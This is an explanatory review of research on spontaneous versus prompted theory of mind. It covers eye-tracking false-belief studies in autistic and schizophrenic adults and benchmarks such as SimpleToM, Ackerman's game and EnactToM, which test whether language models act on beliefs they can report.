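The non-autistic adults scored reliably above zero in both true-belief and false-belief scenes, but the autistic adults did so only in true-belief scenes. Wu and colleagues conclude that many autistic people do not spontaneously reason about false beliefs, although they can when asked.

That conclusion depends on comparing each group with zero, but the claim is about a difference between the groups. Two students who score 52% and 48% can fall on either side of a pass mark without differing in ability. The published means and standard deviations give a p-value of about 0.19 for the difference between the groups on false beliefs, so it could easily be due to chance. On true beliefs, where the autistic adults supposedly had no difficulty, the difference is larger, with a p-value of about 0.05.

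The interaction between group and belief tests the claim directly, because it shows whether the gap between the groups differs between the two kinds of scene. If autistic adults have trouble specifically with false beliefs, the gap should be wider for those. It was slightly narrower (0.12 against 0.18), and the interaction was not significant. The sample was not obviously too small, since the researchers had calculated that 17 people per group would be enough to detect a medium-sized interaction. The autistic group scored lower on both kinds of scene, but this overall difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.054).

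Wu and colleagues reply that predicting the actions of someone with a true belief also involves mentalizing, so a difficulty with mentalizing could lower both scores. They also have some evidence that autistic adults do not simply look ahead less. In the warm-up scenes, before any false belief was involved, the two groups anticipated the actor's reach equally well, with biases of 0.27 and 0.26. A mentalizing difficulty is therefore possible, but if it affects true beliefs as much as false ones, the control cannot separate it from other reasons for looking less at the correct window.

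In another of their false-belief scenes, the puppet moved the object to the other box and left it there, as Anne does with Sally's marble. Neither group looked reliably at the window that fitted the actor's belief; the non-autistic adults averaged −0.10 and the autistic adults −0.06. The closest match to the Sally-Anne test therefore gave no sign that either group was following the belief unasked, although both did well on a much harder test with questions. The researchers attribute this to the mental effort of suppressing one's own knowledge of where the object is. They left the scene out of their main analysis because it did not detect mentalizing even in the non-autistic group. The result is still relevant to language models because it suggests that a gap between asked and unasked performance may not be peculiar to autism.

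### Submentalizing

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes doubts that such films measure mentalizing in anyone. She uses the word submentalizing for general processes, such as attention and memory, that can produce the same behaviour as tracking somebody's belief. Wu and colleagues summarize how she applies this to the 2009 film. In her account, the actor's turning head distracts non-autistic viewers, so they miss or forget what the puppet does next and look at the first window because they themselves think the ball is there. Autistic viewers are less distracted and know that the ball has gone, but they are less likely to predict what people will do.

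The newer eye-tracking data are evidence against this account. While the actor faced away, people in both groups watched the puppet most of the time, for an average of 7.4 seconds, compared with 0.9 seconds on the actor's head. They may have forgotten what they saw, but they were evidently not too distracted to see it. The autistic adults also succeeded in the warm-up scenes, which is hard to reconcile with a general weakness in predicting actions.

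A simpler form of submentalizing is to look wherever the object was last. The main scene used by Wu and colleagues cannot rule this out, because the object is only ever in one box, so its last location is also where the actor believes it to be. The 2009 film was better designed in this respect, since the ball passed through the second box on its way out. Wu and colleagues argue that, in the scene where the object stayed in its new box, this rule would have drawn people's eyes to that box. The non-autistic adults' score of −0.10 leaned toward that box (p = 0.07), so the argument is not decisive.

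Two studies tested the rule directly. In *Is implicit Theory of Mind real but hard to detect?*, Kulke, Wübker and Rakoczy (2019) replaced the ball with chocolate, which the actor clearly wants. They hoped this would make viewers more interested in what she did. In *Why can some implicit Theory of Mind tasks be replicated*, Kulke, Johannsen and Rakoczy (2019) kept the ball and tested children of about five as well as adults. Both studies used three versions of the film, and 25 people of each age group watched each version. In every version, the object goes into the first box, moves to the second and then leaves. In one, the actor turns away after the move, so she thinks the object is in the second box. In another, she turns away before the move, so she thinks it is in the first. In the third, she never turns away, so she knows it has gone.

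The first two columns of the table show the bias towards the window that fits her belief. When she knows the object has gone, no window fits, so the last column shows the bias towards the second box, where the object last was. An asterisk marks a score that differs reliably from zero.

| | She thinks it is in the second box | She thinks it is in the first box | She knows it has gone |
|---|---|---|---|
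| Expected if viewers follow her belief | above 0 | above 0 | about 0 |
| Expected if viewers look where the object was last | above 0 | below 0 | above 0 |
| Adults, chocolate | 0.67* | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Adults, ball | 0.09 | 0.38* | 0.30* |
| Children, ball | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.37* |

Neither account predicts any of the three patterns. The adults who saw the ball looked towards its last location even when the actor knew it wasn't there, which someone following her belief would have no reason to do. But they looked at the first window when she thought the ball was in the first box, which the last-location rule doesn't predict. The adults who saw the chocolate did nearly the opposite. With only 25 people per version, chance may explain much of this disagreement. The researchers found neither account clearly better supported, and after the study with the ball they called the empirical situation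 "puzzling".

### The replication record

Southgate, Senju and Csibra first used the film in 2007, with two-year-olds. The children looked at the window that fitted the actor's false belief, and this result became one of the main pieces of evidence for the fast system in two-system accounts of mentalizing. In *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), including Southgate and Csibra, repeated the study as exactly as they could with 160 children. Only about half of the children looked at the right window, whether or not the actor had a false belief. Because they did not reliably predict her actions at all, the film could not show whether they understood her beliefs. Kampis and colleagues conclude that the 2007 study can no longer serve as evidence that children of this age have theory of mind.

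Adults have done somewhat better. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, made their own close copy of the film. Their two-year-olds failed, but 36 of the 54 adults in the main analysis looked first at the correct window, which is more than expected by chance. But the adults' looking bias was 0.19, less than half the 0.42 reported in 2009, and was not reliably above zero (p = 0.09).

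Even the successes are hard to interpret because researchers have to exclude so many people. Schuwerk and colleagues tested 115 adults to get those 54. They excluded 29 who had not anticipated the actor's reach in the second warm-up scene, when her belief was true, and another 19 who looked at neither window in the test. The study with chocolate had to test 217 adults to reach its planned 125. Excluding people who don't look ahead is reasonable, because their gaze can't reveal what they expect. But the results then describe only people who do look ahead, and they may be unusual in other ways.

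Wu and colleagues report that several studies have repeated the finding that autistic people show no looking bias. This is weaker support than it seems, because a film that doesn't reliably lead anyone to anticipate the actor's reach will also produce a score near zero in autistic people. The informative part of the 2009 result is therefore the comparison group's success. In one of these studies, the groups differed the first time they saw the false-belief scene but not the second, after they had seen where the actor reached. The autistic adults' bias did not differ from chance either time, so it is unclear whether they learned anything from seeing the outcome.

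The best evidence that adults do something like mentalizing without being asked comes from a multi-laboratory study by Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, which tested 703 adults and 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months. Adults looked ahead differently depending on whether a character knew something or was ignorant of it. Toddlers did not, although in pilot studies they had looked ahead to where a character's goal would take it. Larger samples may not settle the question for toddlers. In *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) review a decade of such collaborations and conclude that testing more infants cannot remove some of the methods' limits.

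The collaboration did not test false beliefs. A viewer can tell a knowing character from an ignorant one using only the rule about seeing and knowing, which is part of the shortcut that Schidelko and Rakoczy describe. The adult result is good evidence that people keep track of who has seen what without being asked, but it does not show whether they also represent what the ignorant person believes instead.

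### People who do better without the question

If mentalizing when asked and mentalizing unasked are separate abilities, some people should show the opposite pattern, failing when asked but passing when not asked. Researchers have suggested that this happens in schizophrenia. In *Preserved implicit mentalizing in schizophrenia despite poor explicit performance*, Roux, Smith and colleagues (2016) showed short films of two triangles to 29 people with schizophrenia and 29 without it. In some films, the triangles move at random. In others, one acts towards a goal, such as chasing the other, and in the rest, one seems to influence what the other thinks, for instance by tricking it. The participants knew only that they would have to describe what they saw.

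The people with schizophrenia described the films with goals or tricks less accurately than the other group and attributed less intention to the triangles. Their descriptions were about as long as the other group's and equally accurate for the random films, so they did not have a general problem with describing. Their eye movements were also much the same. As the films moved from random drifting to goals to tricks, both groups rested their gaze for longer and kept it on the triangles more. Roux and colleagues conclude that people with schizophrenia perceive intentions but have trouble reporting them.

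The eye movements may be weak evidence. Earlier work cited in the study found that the triangles' motion can by itself explain why gaze differs between the films about goals and those about tricks, whatever viewers make of them. Failing to find a difference between two groups of 29 also doesn't show that they are alike.

Calling this the reverse of the autism result is also a problem, because the two studies made different comparisons. Senju and colleagues changed both the cue and the type of response between their tests. The spoken tests included a question about a mental state and took a verbal answer, while the film test had no such question and recorded gaze. Roux and colleagues took both of their measures from the same films, and nothing in the instructions pointed to a mental state. Their result shows a difference between gaze and verbal responses, but it doesn't show the effect of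 adding a cue. By the definition used here for language models, both measures test uncued mentalizing, and the people with schizophrenia did worse on one of them.

Two reviews from the same research group divide the evidence by type of response. Csulak and colleagues combined five studies that used non-verbal responses, such as choosing the right ending for a picture story, and found that people with schizophrenia were less accurate than others by 0.40 standard deviations. Hajnal and colleagues combined studies of spontaneous verbal descriptions and similar tasks, with 526 patients and 536 controls, and found a larger difference of 0.97 standard deviations in how well people captured the intended meaning. Hajnal and colleagues classify the triangle descriptions as spontaneous mentalizing, although Roux and colleagues call them explicit in one of the included studies. Whichever label is right,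 neither review supports the idea that people with schizophrenia have difficulty only when someone asks. Csulak and colleagues conclude that the non-verbal abilities are less affected, and that some parts, such as detecting that a movement is intentional, may be largely intact.

A clearer case of the reverse pattern, failing when asked but passing when not asked, may come from the study by Ellis and colleagues. It also included nine children with Cornelia de Lange syndrome and nine boys with fragile X syndrome, two genetic conditions that often involve intellectual disability. Nearly all of them scored close to zero on the false-belief questions, although many knew enough words to follow them. On the film, their looking bias was similar to the neurotypical children's and higher than the autistic children's. But the groups are very small, and neither group's bias was reliably above zero on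 its own. The film's true-belief control also failed, since even the neurotypical children showed no reliable bias there. The researchers analysed only the false-belief scenes.

### Objections to the deficit account

The 2009 experiment grew out of an older idea, that autistic people lack the capacity to mentalize, which some researchers called mindblindness. When many autistic people turned out to pass false-belief tests, supporters of the idea proposed that the deficit was in spontaneous rather than explicit mentalizing. The psychologist Morton Ann Gernsbacher and Remi Yergeau, a scholar of rhetoric who is autistic, argued in 2019 that the whole claim fails empirically. They argue that some non-autistic people also do poorly on theory-of-mind tasks, that not all autistic people do, that key findings have not replicated, and that the tasks correlate weakly with one another and with actual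 social behavior. They also argue that the claim harms autistic people by casting doubt on their ability to understand others or even themselves.

The groups overlap a good deal in every study that reports individual results. In the 2009 study, eight of the 19 adults with Asperger syndrome looked first at the correct window, as did 13 of the 17 adults without it. Among the children tested by Ellis and colleagues, eight of the 22 autistic children and 22 of the 34 neurotypical children had a looking bias above zero. A difference in averages of this size can't be used to predict what a particular autistic person will do, let alone to justify saying that autistic people don't think about other minds.

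It is also unclear how glancing at a window in the film relates to everyday social interaction. Researchers often present the film as an explanation of why autistic people who pass false-belief tests still find such interaction difficult. Ellis and colleagues, who favour such tasks, acknowledge that little is known about whether performance on them is related to autistic characteristics. Difficulty in an interaction may also come from the other person, which a task using a film of a stranger reaching for a ball can't measure.

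Others start from neurodiversity, which Zimmer (2025), in *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development*, describes as the natural range of variation in neurological development, including autism. On this view, a difference in where people look needs explaining, but calling it a deficit requires a further argument that looking elsewhere is worse. That argument would be weak for the film, because viewers lose nothing if they fail to predict the actor's reach, and an autistic viewer who looks equally at two empty boxes has made no mistake about where the ball is.

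The difference found in 2009 between how often autistic and non-autistic adults mentalize unasked may be real but small. However, the evidence for it is too weak to present it as an established fact about autism, as papers about AI sometimes do.

### What carries over to language models

A language model could score well on theory of mind questions and still fail to mentalize when not asked. This remains possible even if the same claim about autistic adults turns out to be wrong, because it depends on the logic of the tests. Finding out whether any model is like this requires experiments on models.

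The clinical studies, including their flaws, also suggest how to test language models. A tester who removes the question from cases like Ana's has to compare the drop in accuracy with the drop on true-belief controls, just as Wu and colleagues needed to find a wider gap between their groups on false beliefs than on true ones. The tester should also change only the cue and collect the same kind of response both times, which Senju and colleagues did not do. Nijhof, Bardi and colleagues (2018), in *Brain activity for spontaneous and explicit mentalizing in adults with autism*, came closer to this and found no behavioural difference between autistic and other adults in either the spontaneous or the explicit condition.

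Testing models also avoids some of the practical problems of testing people. A tester can run the same model on thousands of cases, so its score need not depend on a single response, and can start each case afresh so that the model learns nothing from the previous one. The tester also doesn't have to discard half the results because a participant was looking elsewhere.

The clinical explanations are harder to apply to language models. Compensation means using a learned, verbal method to do what other people do in another way. A language model learned nearly everything from text, and there is no reason to think that its verbal answers make up for lacking some other way of mentalizing. If an assistant reports Ana's belief correctly when asked but sends the wrong file when not asked, the cause might be its training, its instructions or how it reads a log. Calling the assistant autistic would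 not identify the cause. It would also associate autistic people with a software fault because of a difference that researchers have struggled to reproduce.

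## Whether models use the beliefs they can report

An assistant might correctly say that Ana is thinking of Monday's report and still send Tuesday's without comment. To measure how often this happens, a tester has to both ask a model about someone's belief and give it a task that depends on that belief. Pei Zhou and colleagues did this in 2023 with a test called Thinking for Doing. According to *EnactToM*'s review of earlier work, they found that language models tracked beliefs but failed to act on them. The same pattern has since appeared in two larger tests, one using short stories and the other using simulated households where several models have to work together.

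### Mary and the mouldy crisps

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps in it, and Mary takes the can to the supermarket till. The story doesn't mention what Mary sees or thinks, so a reader has to infer that she doesn't know about the mould because she can't see into the closed can.

Each story comes with three questions. The awareness question is whether Mary is likely to know about the mould (she isn't). The behaviour question is whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould (she will pay). For the judgement question, the model is told that she paid and must say whether that was reasonable (it was). The awareness question is explicit, and the other two are applied.

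The stories cover ten kinds of situation in which people lack information, such as hidden faults in second-hand goods, locked phones, and cheating in another room. GPT-4, Claude and two newer models wrote 3,600 candidate stories. Gu and colleagues kept a story only if three annotators, who had passed a strict qualifying test, all accepted it. The annotators checked that the person was unlikely to notice the key fact, and that one of the two behaviours made sense only if the person knew it and the other only if they didn't. About a third of the stories were kept.

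Gu and colleagues tested 21 models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of them. Guessing would score 50% on every question.

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

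All 21 models did worse on behaviour than on awareness, and all but five small or old ones did even worse on judgement. Reasoning before answering seems to help, but not reliably. The two best models both do it, but OpenAI's o1, the successor to o1-preview, scored only 58.8% on behaviour, and 60.2% when set to reason harder.

Many of the judgement scores are far below 50%, so the models weren't guessing. They consistently answered as if Mary knew about the mould. The same error, treating characters as if they knew whatever the model has read, appears in a story about Emily, who has a venomous snake in her toolbox. A neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox, and GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control rather than offer to help.

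The formula for initiation gives a rough estimate of how often GPT-5 took the character's ignorance into account, if we treat the behaviour question as the uncued case. Suppose that when GPT-5 considers what Mary knows, it predicts her behaviour as accurately as it reports her awareness (a = 0.985), and that otherwise it predicts from the facts alone and is always wrong (r = 0). Then i = 0.644 / 0.985, or about 65%. The same calculation for judgement gives 41%. The stories are identical, so either the judgement question leads the model to think about Mary less often or it is harder for some other reason. On these assumptions, 65% is also a maximum, because a model that overlooked the mould entirely would correctly predict that Mary pays without considering her, which would make r higher and i lower.

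### Objections to the SimpleToM result

The characters never know the key fact, so the right answer to the awareness question is "no" in all 1,147 stories. LLaMA2 did well on the original faux pas test by answering "didn't know" regardless of the story, and a model with that habit would score 100% on the awareness question. Gu and colleagues left out true-belief stories because such stories can't show on their own whether a model is reasoning about beliefs. That reason doesn't apply if each true-belief story is paired with the original version. If Mary opened the can and looked inside, a model that tracks what she knows should change its answers to all three questions.

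Without such pairs, it is hard to be sure that the awareness scores reflect understanding. GPT-3.5 got only 36.5% of the awareness questions right, so not every model answers "no" automatically. But testing true beliefs can reveal faults that testing false beliefs misses, as it did when the verb "thinks" misled OLMo 2. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* reports that this fault appeared suddenly, late in one model's training.

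Gu and colleagues collected human answers to 150 questions about 50 of the stories. Accuracy stayed high on all three kinds of question and dropped much less than the models' did, which partly answers the objection that people might also find the applied questions harder. The sample is small, and the annotators had already removed stories in which the behaviour was unclear, so people were bound to do fairly well on the behaviour question. People's success on the judgement question is more informative, because the annotators had not checked that question.

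"Reasonable" is still ambiguous. Buying mouldy crisps is sensible given what Mary knows, but it is also a mistake, so a model that answers "not reasonable" may be judging the purchase rather than Mary. Gu and colleagues tried other wordings with three models. In some they asked whether Mary was wrong to pay, and in others they offered "irresponsible" as the alternative to "reasonable". None of the three models scored above 30% with any wording. The low scores are therefore not a quirk of one phrase, but "wrong" is ambiguous in the same way.

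Some of the items are also debatable. In one story, William has an infected spider bite on his stomach, and a coworker invites him to a beach volleyball tournament. The question is whether it was reasonable for the coworker to expect William to accept enthusiastically. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered that it wasn't, because William might have had other reasons to decline. Gu and colleagues count this as an error, but even a coworker who didn't know about the bite could be presuming too much. The behaviour scores are therefore better evidence than the judgement scores.

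But the behaviour question, like other applied questions, is still a cue, and its two answer options add another. "Report the moldy chips" makes sense only if she knows about the mould, so the option is a strong hint that the answer depends on her knowledge. Many models failed even with this help, which suggests they would do worse without it. However, the option may also mislead them, because the story, unlike a log, has just drawn attention to the mould.

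### Differences between stories and between tests

The models' behaviour scores varied greatly with the situation. They were highest, and close to the awareness scores, for stories where someone promotes a healthcare product with an undisclosed drawback. Gu and colleagues suggest that safety training makes models more alert when health is involved. That explanation is odd, because a model that was only alert to danger should predict, wrongly, that the customer will avoid the product.

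The wording of the healthcare stories may better explain the models' results on them. In Gu and colleagues' example, a sports therapist "knows" that a cream contains a banned substance and praises it to an athlete to earn a commission. The story uses mental-state words for the therapist but not for the athlete, and a deception makes sense only if the victim is unaware. If the other healthcare stories are similar, the models did best where the text itself indicated a difference in knowledge.

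Three of the models also did better on judgement when the story involved something unexpected inside a container. Gu and colleagues point out that these stories resemble the classic test with a mislabelled container, so familiarity may have helped.

Saxena and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with three smaller open-weight models and found gaps of 21 to 72 points between awareness and the two applied questions combined. One of their models, Llama-3.1-8B, was also in the original study, and its scores differ considerably:

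| Llama-3.1-8B | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | 88.1 | 38.5 | 54.6 |
| Saxena and colleagues | 99.4 | 28.9 | 26.2 |

The model and the questions appear to be the same, so the difference probably comes from the prompt or the scoring. The gap between awareness and behaviour is large in both studies, but the 28-point difference on judgement is another reason not to rely on that question.

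The gap is also much smaller on other benchmarks. On OpenToM, which has longer stories with several characters, Saxena and colleagues found differences of −0.8 to 8.5 points. On DynToM, which follows characters' mental states over time, one of the models did 7.3 points better on the applied questions. These comparisons are looser because neither benchmark asks matched questions about the same fact, as SimpleToM does. *DialToM* (2026) lists another benchmark, RecToM, on which models were better at inferring mental states than at predicting behaviour. Overall, the gap seems to be real but not a constant feature of how language models handle beliefs.

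### Models released in 2026

The SimpleToM results for 2026 models are hard to interpret. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) used 891 SimpleToM questions and reports one score per model across all question types. GPT-5.6-Luna scored 49.7% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 67.0%. These scores aren't comparable with those from the original study, because GPT-3.5 scored 55.2% on this selection and 24.4% on the full set. GPT-5's higher average of 67.7% in the original study therefore doesn't show that OpenAI's models have got worse. *Jev-ToM* also didn't include the strongest models of 2026.

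Chung and colleagues mainly tested Jev, a system that chooses from a list of answers and gives each a probability. When Jev assigned at least 90% to its choice, it was wrong less than 10% of the time on seven of the nine benchmarks, but 34.9% of the time on SimpleToM. As with GPT-4o's judgement scores, this looks like a consistent mistake rather than uncertainty. They also gave Jev a related question about a mental state, along with a predicted answer, before it made a further judgement. Jev improved, mostly because of the question rather than the answer, so a question about someone's mind can work as a cue even when it supplies no information.

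*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) provides better evidence about newer models, using a text game in which they act instead of predicting what somebody else will do. The model reads that several people, including its teammate B, are in a room where objects go into and out of containers. People leave and come back. The model then reads an announcement, for instance that B will have to say what is in the bag. A correct answer earns the team a point. Before B answers, the model can either tell B what the bag contains, which loses the team half a point, or pass, which has no penalty. The model should tell B if someone swapped the contents while B was outside, but pass if B's belief is already correct. The second case is the true-belief control that SimpleToM lacks.

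Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024. When they had to act without reasoning first, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance, while the most recent ones did about as well as people at taking account of what others knew. With written reasoning, the best models were nearly perfect. The human group was ten people recruited through AI alignment Slack channels, so their results show little more than that the tasks are clear and possible. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) also found that GPT-5 did as well as people in a different kind of game.

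The newer models' success in Ackerman's game doesn't seem to come from a simple rule. Adding irrelevant events to the scenarios had only small and inconsistent effects on models that acted without reasoning. Adding events that changed what someone knew or believed lowered these models' scores, as one would expect if they were tracking knowledge and beliefs.

Ackerman ran two further experiments on some of the more capable models with reasoning switched off. The first replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed. On the scenarios that contrast true and false beliefs, average accuracy rose from 64.3% to 97.4%, so the models evidently understood the rules and could choose the right action once they had this information. The second kept the story but asked about B instead of requesting an action, and the models correctly reported B's false belief 99.7% of the time.

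In the scenarios where B either knows what is in the container or is mistaken about it, the models answered 95.0% of the questions about B's knowledge correctly and chose the right action 89.3% of the time, a gap of 5.7 points. This is a fairer comparison of reporting a belief and using it than the one that gives a gap of 35 points, because the question in that comparison covered only false beliefs, while the usual mistake in the game was telling B something that B already believed. False-belief scenarios alone would have missed this mistake, because a model that always tells B what is in the container would pass every one.

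Without reasoning, all the models did badly when they had been out of the room and needed to ask B what had changed. They acted correctly about half the time, which is about what chance would give. They did little better when asked directly whether they knew, so they had hardly any knowledge to use.

### Households with locked rooms

*EnactToM* makes coordination much harder. Two to four simulated agents, each controlled by a language model, must put objects in the right places and open or close furniture. Each agent can enter only some rooms, has private information and can send a limited number of messages. Success depends on giving the right partner the right information in time.

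In one task, a picture frame has to go on a particular kitchen cabinet. Agent 0 knows which cabinet but may not enter the kitchen. Agent 1 knows where the frame is but may not enter that room, and agent 2 knows neither fact. Each can send one message. While agent 0 spent 15 turns on other jobs, agent 1 guessed the cabinet and told agent 2 to put the frame there, which agent 2 did. Agent 0 sent the correct location only after that, when it was too late for anyone to move the frame.

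A task's goal can include what agents know as well as physical facts, for example that the fridge is open and that agent 0 knows this. The physical part determines whether the agents have completed the task. The knowledge part becomes a belief probe, a question the agents are asked at the end, such as what state agent 0 thinks the fridge is in. Each task therefore has a matching test of whether the agents can report what their partners know.

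The benchmark has 300 tasks, half of them in a "hard" split. Seven models, including Gemini-Pro, GPT-5.4 and o3, attempted each task three times. On the hard split, no model completed any task three times out of three, yet the models answered the probes correctly 45% of the time on average. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the task score requires success on all three attempts while the probe score is an average over single attempts. The next table applies the same standard to both, averaging the published scores over the seven models.

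| | Standard: task completed | Standard: probes correct | Hard: task completed | Hard: probes correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempt | 18.7% | 19.1% | 5.2% | 45.0% |
| All three attempts | 5.7% | 6.1% | 0% | 16.4% |

The gap appears only on the hard split. On the standard split, Gemini-Flash completed tasks more often (42.5%) than it answered probes correctly (27.5%). The way the hard tasks were chosen helped produce the gap. A language model wrote the tasks using earlier ones as examples, and for the hard split, 90% of those examples were tasks that other models had failed. An appendix also describes a filter that accepts a task only if a model fails it with partial information. Such tasks are useful for finding weaknesses, but a low completion rate on them is a poor measure of how often models fail in general.

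The selection doesn't explain why the models did more than twice as well on the hard split's probes. DeepSeek-v3.2 went from 0% to 36.7%, which is unlikely to reflect a change in its ability to mentalize. Perhaps partners' beliefs are easier to predict when agents fail to move or open anything, because the furniture stays as it was. The scores are also based on fewer tasks than the size of the benchmark suggests. They are all consistent with 40 tasks per split but not with 150, since 12.5% of 150 isn't a whole number. A model with no successes in 40 tasks could still have a true rate of reliable success as high as 7%.

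### Planning and communication

An agent in such a household has to find objects, remember who may go where, and make the best use of one or two messages. It could fail at any of these without failing at mentalizing. *EnactToM* controls for this by first running each task with everyone's private information shared, and rejecting the task if the agents still fail. Without this step, 51% of the tasks would have been impossible for the agents even with full information. Agents also get twice as many turns and messages in the main test as in the control.

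The control shows that the agents could handle the physical side of each task. But sharing everyone's information removes most of the need to communicate, as well as the need to consider what partners know. The control therefore can't distinguish an agent that doesn't think about its partners from one that does but plans its messages badly. In one failure, an agent tried to message a partner it couldn't reach, was told which partner it could message, used its message to that partner on something unimportant, and then tried the unreachable partner again. The researchers count this as a failure of theory of mind, but it could equally be a failure to learn from an error message.

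They examined 40 failures by hand and attributed 37 to breakdowns in coordinating knowledge. Some look like failures to consider a partner. In eight cases, an agent did its physical job but never made sure that the partner who needed to know was told. It would be useful to add Ackerman's list of what each player knows. If agents still failed after reading such a list for their partners, without learning the private facts themselves, the problem would probably be planning or communication.

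The timing of the probes creates another difficulty, because the agents answer at the end of a task, after reading all the messages and results available to them. An agent may correctly report what its partner didn't know, but have learned this only after it had to act. A gap between its answer and its action would then reflect information that arrived too late.

The agents also receive cues. One of the private instructions that the researchers give as a good example tells an agent that, by the end, it must be confident a teammate knows that a stand is open. The instruction doesn't say how to achieve this, but it explicitly mentions the teammate's knowledge. When the researchers allowed instructions that also said whom to ask and what to pass on, the average success rate rose from 26.7% to 43.5%.

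### Ranking the tests by how strongly they cue

The strongest cue is a question about one person's belief in one fact, but a request can also mention mental states in general without specifying which ones matter. In *OmniToM*, Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026) had models list the relevant beliefs of every character in a story, including beliefs about other people's beliefs. The best model scored 61.6% on a measure that penalizes both missing and wrong beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the reference lists after the researchers checked its work against human annotations for 21 stories, so some apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements. Even so, models are clearly worse at working out which beliefs matter than at answering a question about one of them.

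The table ranks the tests from the strongest cue to the weakest. The order is partly a matter of judgement, especially in the middle.

| Test | What points to a mental state | What the model has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleToM awareness question, *EnactToM* probes | A question about what a named person knows or believes | The answer |
| Belief lists of Bawatneh and colleagues | A request for all the characters' relevant beliefs | Which beliefs matter, and to whom they belong |
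| SimpleToM behaviour question | A question about a named person, with an option that fits only if she knows the fact | That her knowledge decides the answer |
| SimpleToM judgement question | A question about whether her action was reasonable | That her knowledge matters to the judgement |
| Ackerman's game | An announcement that a teammate must answer a question, and an option to tell them | Whether the teammate needs help |
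| *EnactToM* tasks | Separate private information, and sometimes a goal about what a teammate knows | Whom to tell, what and when |
| Repeated games of Riemer and colleagues | A record of another player's moves | That predicting the next move would help |
| Ana's report | Names and times in a log | That anyone's belief matters at all |

Scores don't fall steadily from the top of this table to the bottom. The best reasoning models are nearly perfect in Ackerman's game, but GPT-5 got only 64.4% of the behaviour questions right in SimpleToM, which gives models more of a cue. The tests also differ in other ways, including the models tested, the length of the material and the planning required. Comparisons within a single test come closer to changing only the cue. SimpleToM asks three questions about each story, and Ackerman replaces an action with a question.

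No test in the table that researchers have given to models removes every pointer to a mental state. Tests with robots come closer in one respect, because the robot has to decide whether to help at all. In *MindPower* (2025), models that process images as well as text have to notice that someone is wrong about where an object is, and correct the mistake. People did better than all the models. But a robot that hands people whatever they seem to be looking for would often succeed, because it can choose the right action just by finding out where the object is, even if its reasoning about the person is wrong.

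*MindHelper* (2026) makes this harder by requiring the robot to stay silent about a false belief unless it gets in the way of what the person is doing. In one example, an apple is in the fridge, but David thinks it is somewhere else. The robot waits until he fails to find the apple, then brings it to him. The test can therefore identify a robot that corrects every mistake it notices. However, the robot's procedure starts with inferring whether someone has a false belief or an unstated goal, so the task itself prompts the robot to consider mental states. A robot could also respond to David's unsuccessful search without considering what he believes. Ana gives no such sign when she says "send it", because as far as she knows, nothing has gone wrong.

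## What is missing when a model reports a belief but does not use it

*Agentic Large Language Models* lists three possible explanations for the gap between reporting a belief and using it. The model may lack a capacity that the task requires. It may have the capacity but not use it until something prompts it to. Or it may represent the belief internally without that representation affecting its behavior. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, but the most common experiment can't distinguish between the last two.

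### What each explanation predicts

A model that has just said what Ana believes can evidently infer the belief. If the model lacks an ability, it must be the ability to work out what follows from the belief, for instance that Ana will quote the wrong figures to the client. In that case, writing her belief into the prompt should help very little.

If the problem is initiation, the model can do all of this but doesn't start without a cue. A general instruction to consider what people know should be enough to start it, because it can do the rest itself. Without such a cue, researchers looking inside the model should find no sign that it has worked out Ana's belief.

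One possibility is that the model works out the belief whether or not anyone asks, but the belief is disconnected from its choice of action, so it acts on the facts instead. In that case, researchers should be able to read the belief from the model's internal activity as it chooses an action, and altering the activity that encodes the belief should not change the action. Writing the belief into the prompt may still help, because the model then has it as text.

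| Explanation | General instruction to consider mental states | The belief written into the prompt | Inside the model as it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity lacking | No help | Little help | Belief may be present, but the model can't work out what follows |
| Not initiated | Helps | Helps | No belief until something cues it |
| Not connected to action | Little help | Helps | Belief present, but changing it doesn't change the action |

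A model could also have more than one of these problems, or different ones on different tasks.

### SimpleToM's reminder experiment

Gu and colleagues asked three of the models they tested whether, for example, Mary was likely to know about the mouldy crisps. They then included that question and the model's own answer in the prompt for the behaviour or judgement question. They also tried two weaker kinds of help, a standing instruction to consider "the mental state of all the entities involved" and a request to think step by step. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

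| | No help | General advice | Step by step | Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, behaviour | 49.5 | 47.3 | 62.8 | 82.8 |
| Llama-3.1-405B, behaviour | 58.2 | 64.5 | 57.2 | 89.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, behaviour | 67.0 | 68.9 | 77.2 | 96.9 |
| GPT-4o, judgement | 15.3 | 14.9 | 39.2 | 42.2 |
| Llama-3.1-405B, judgement | 10.0 | 9.9 | 35.2 | 25.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judgement | 24.9 | 27.1 | 39.4 | 84.1 |

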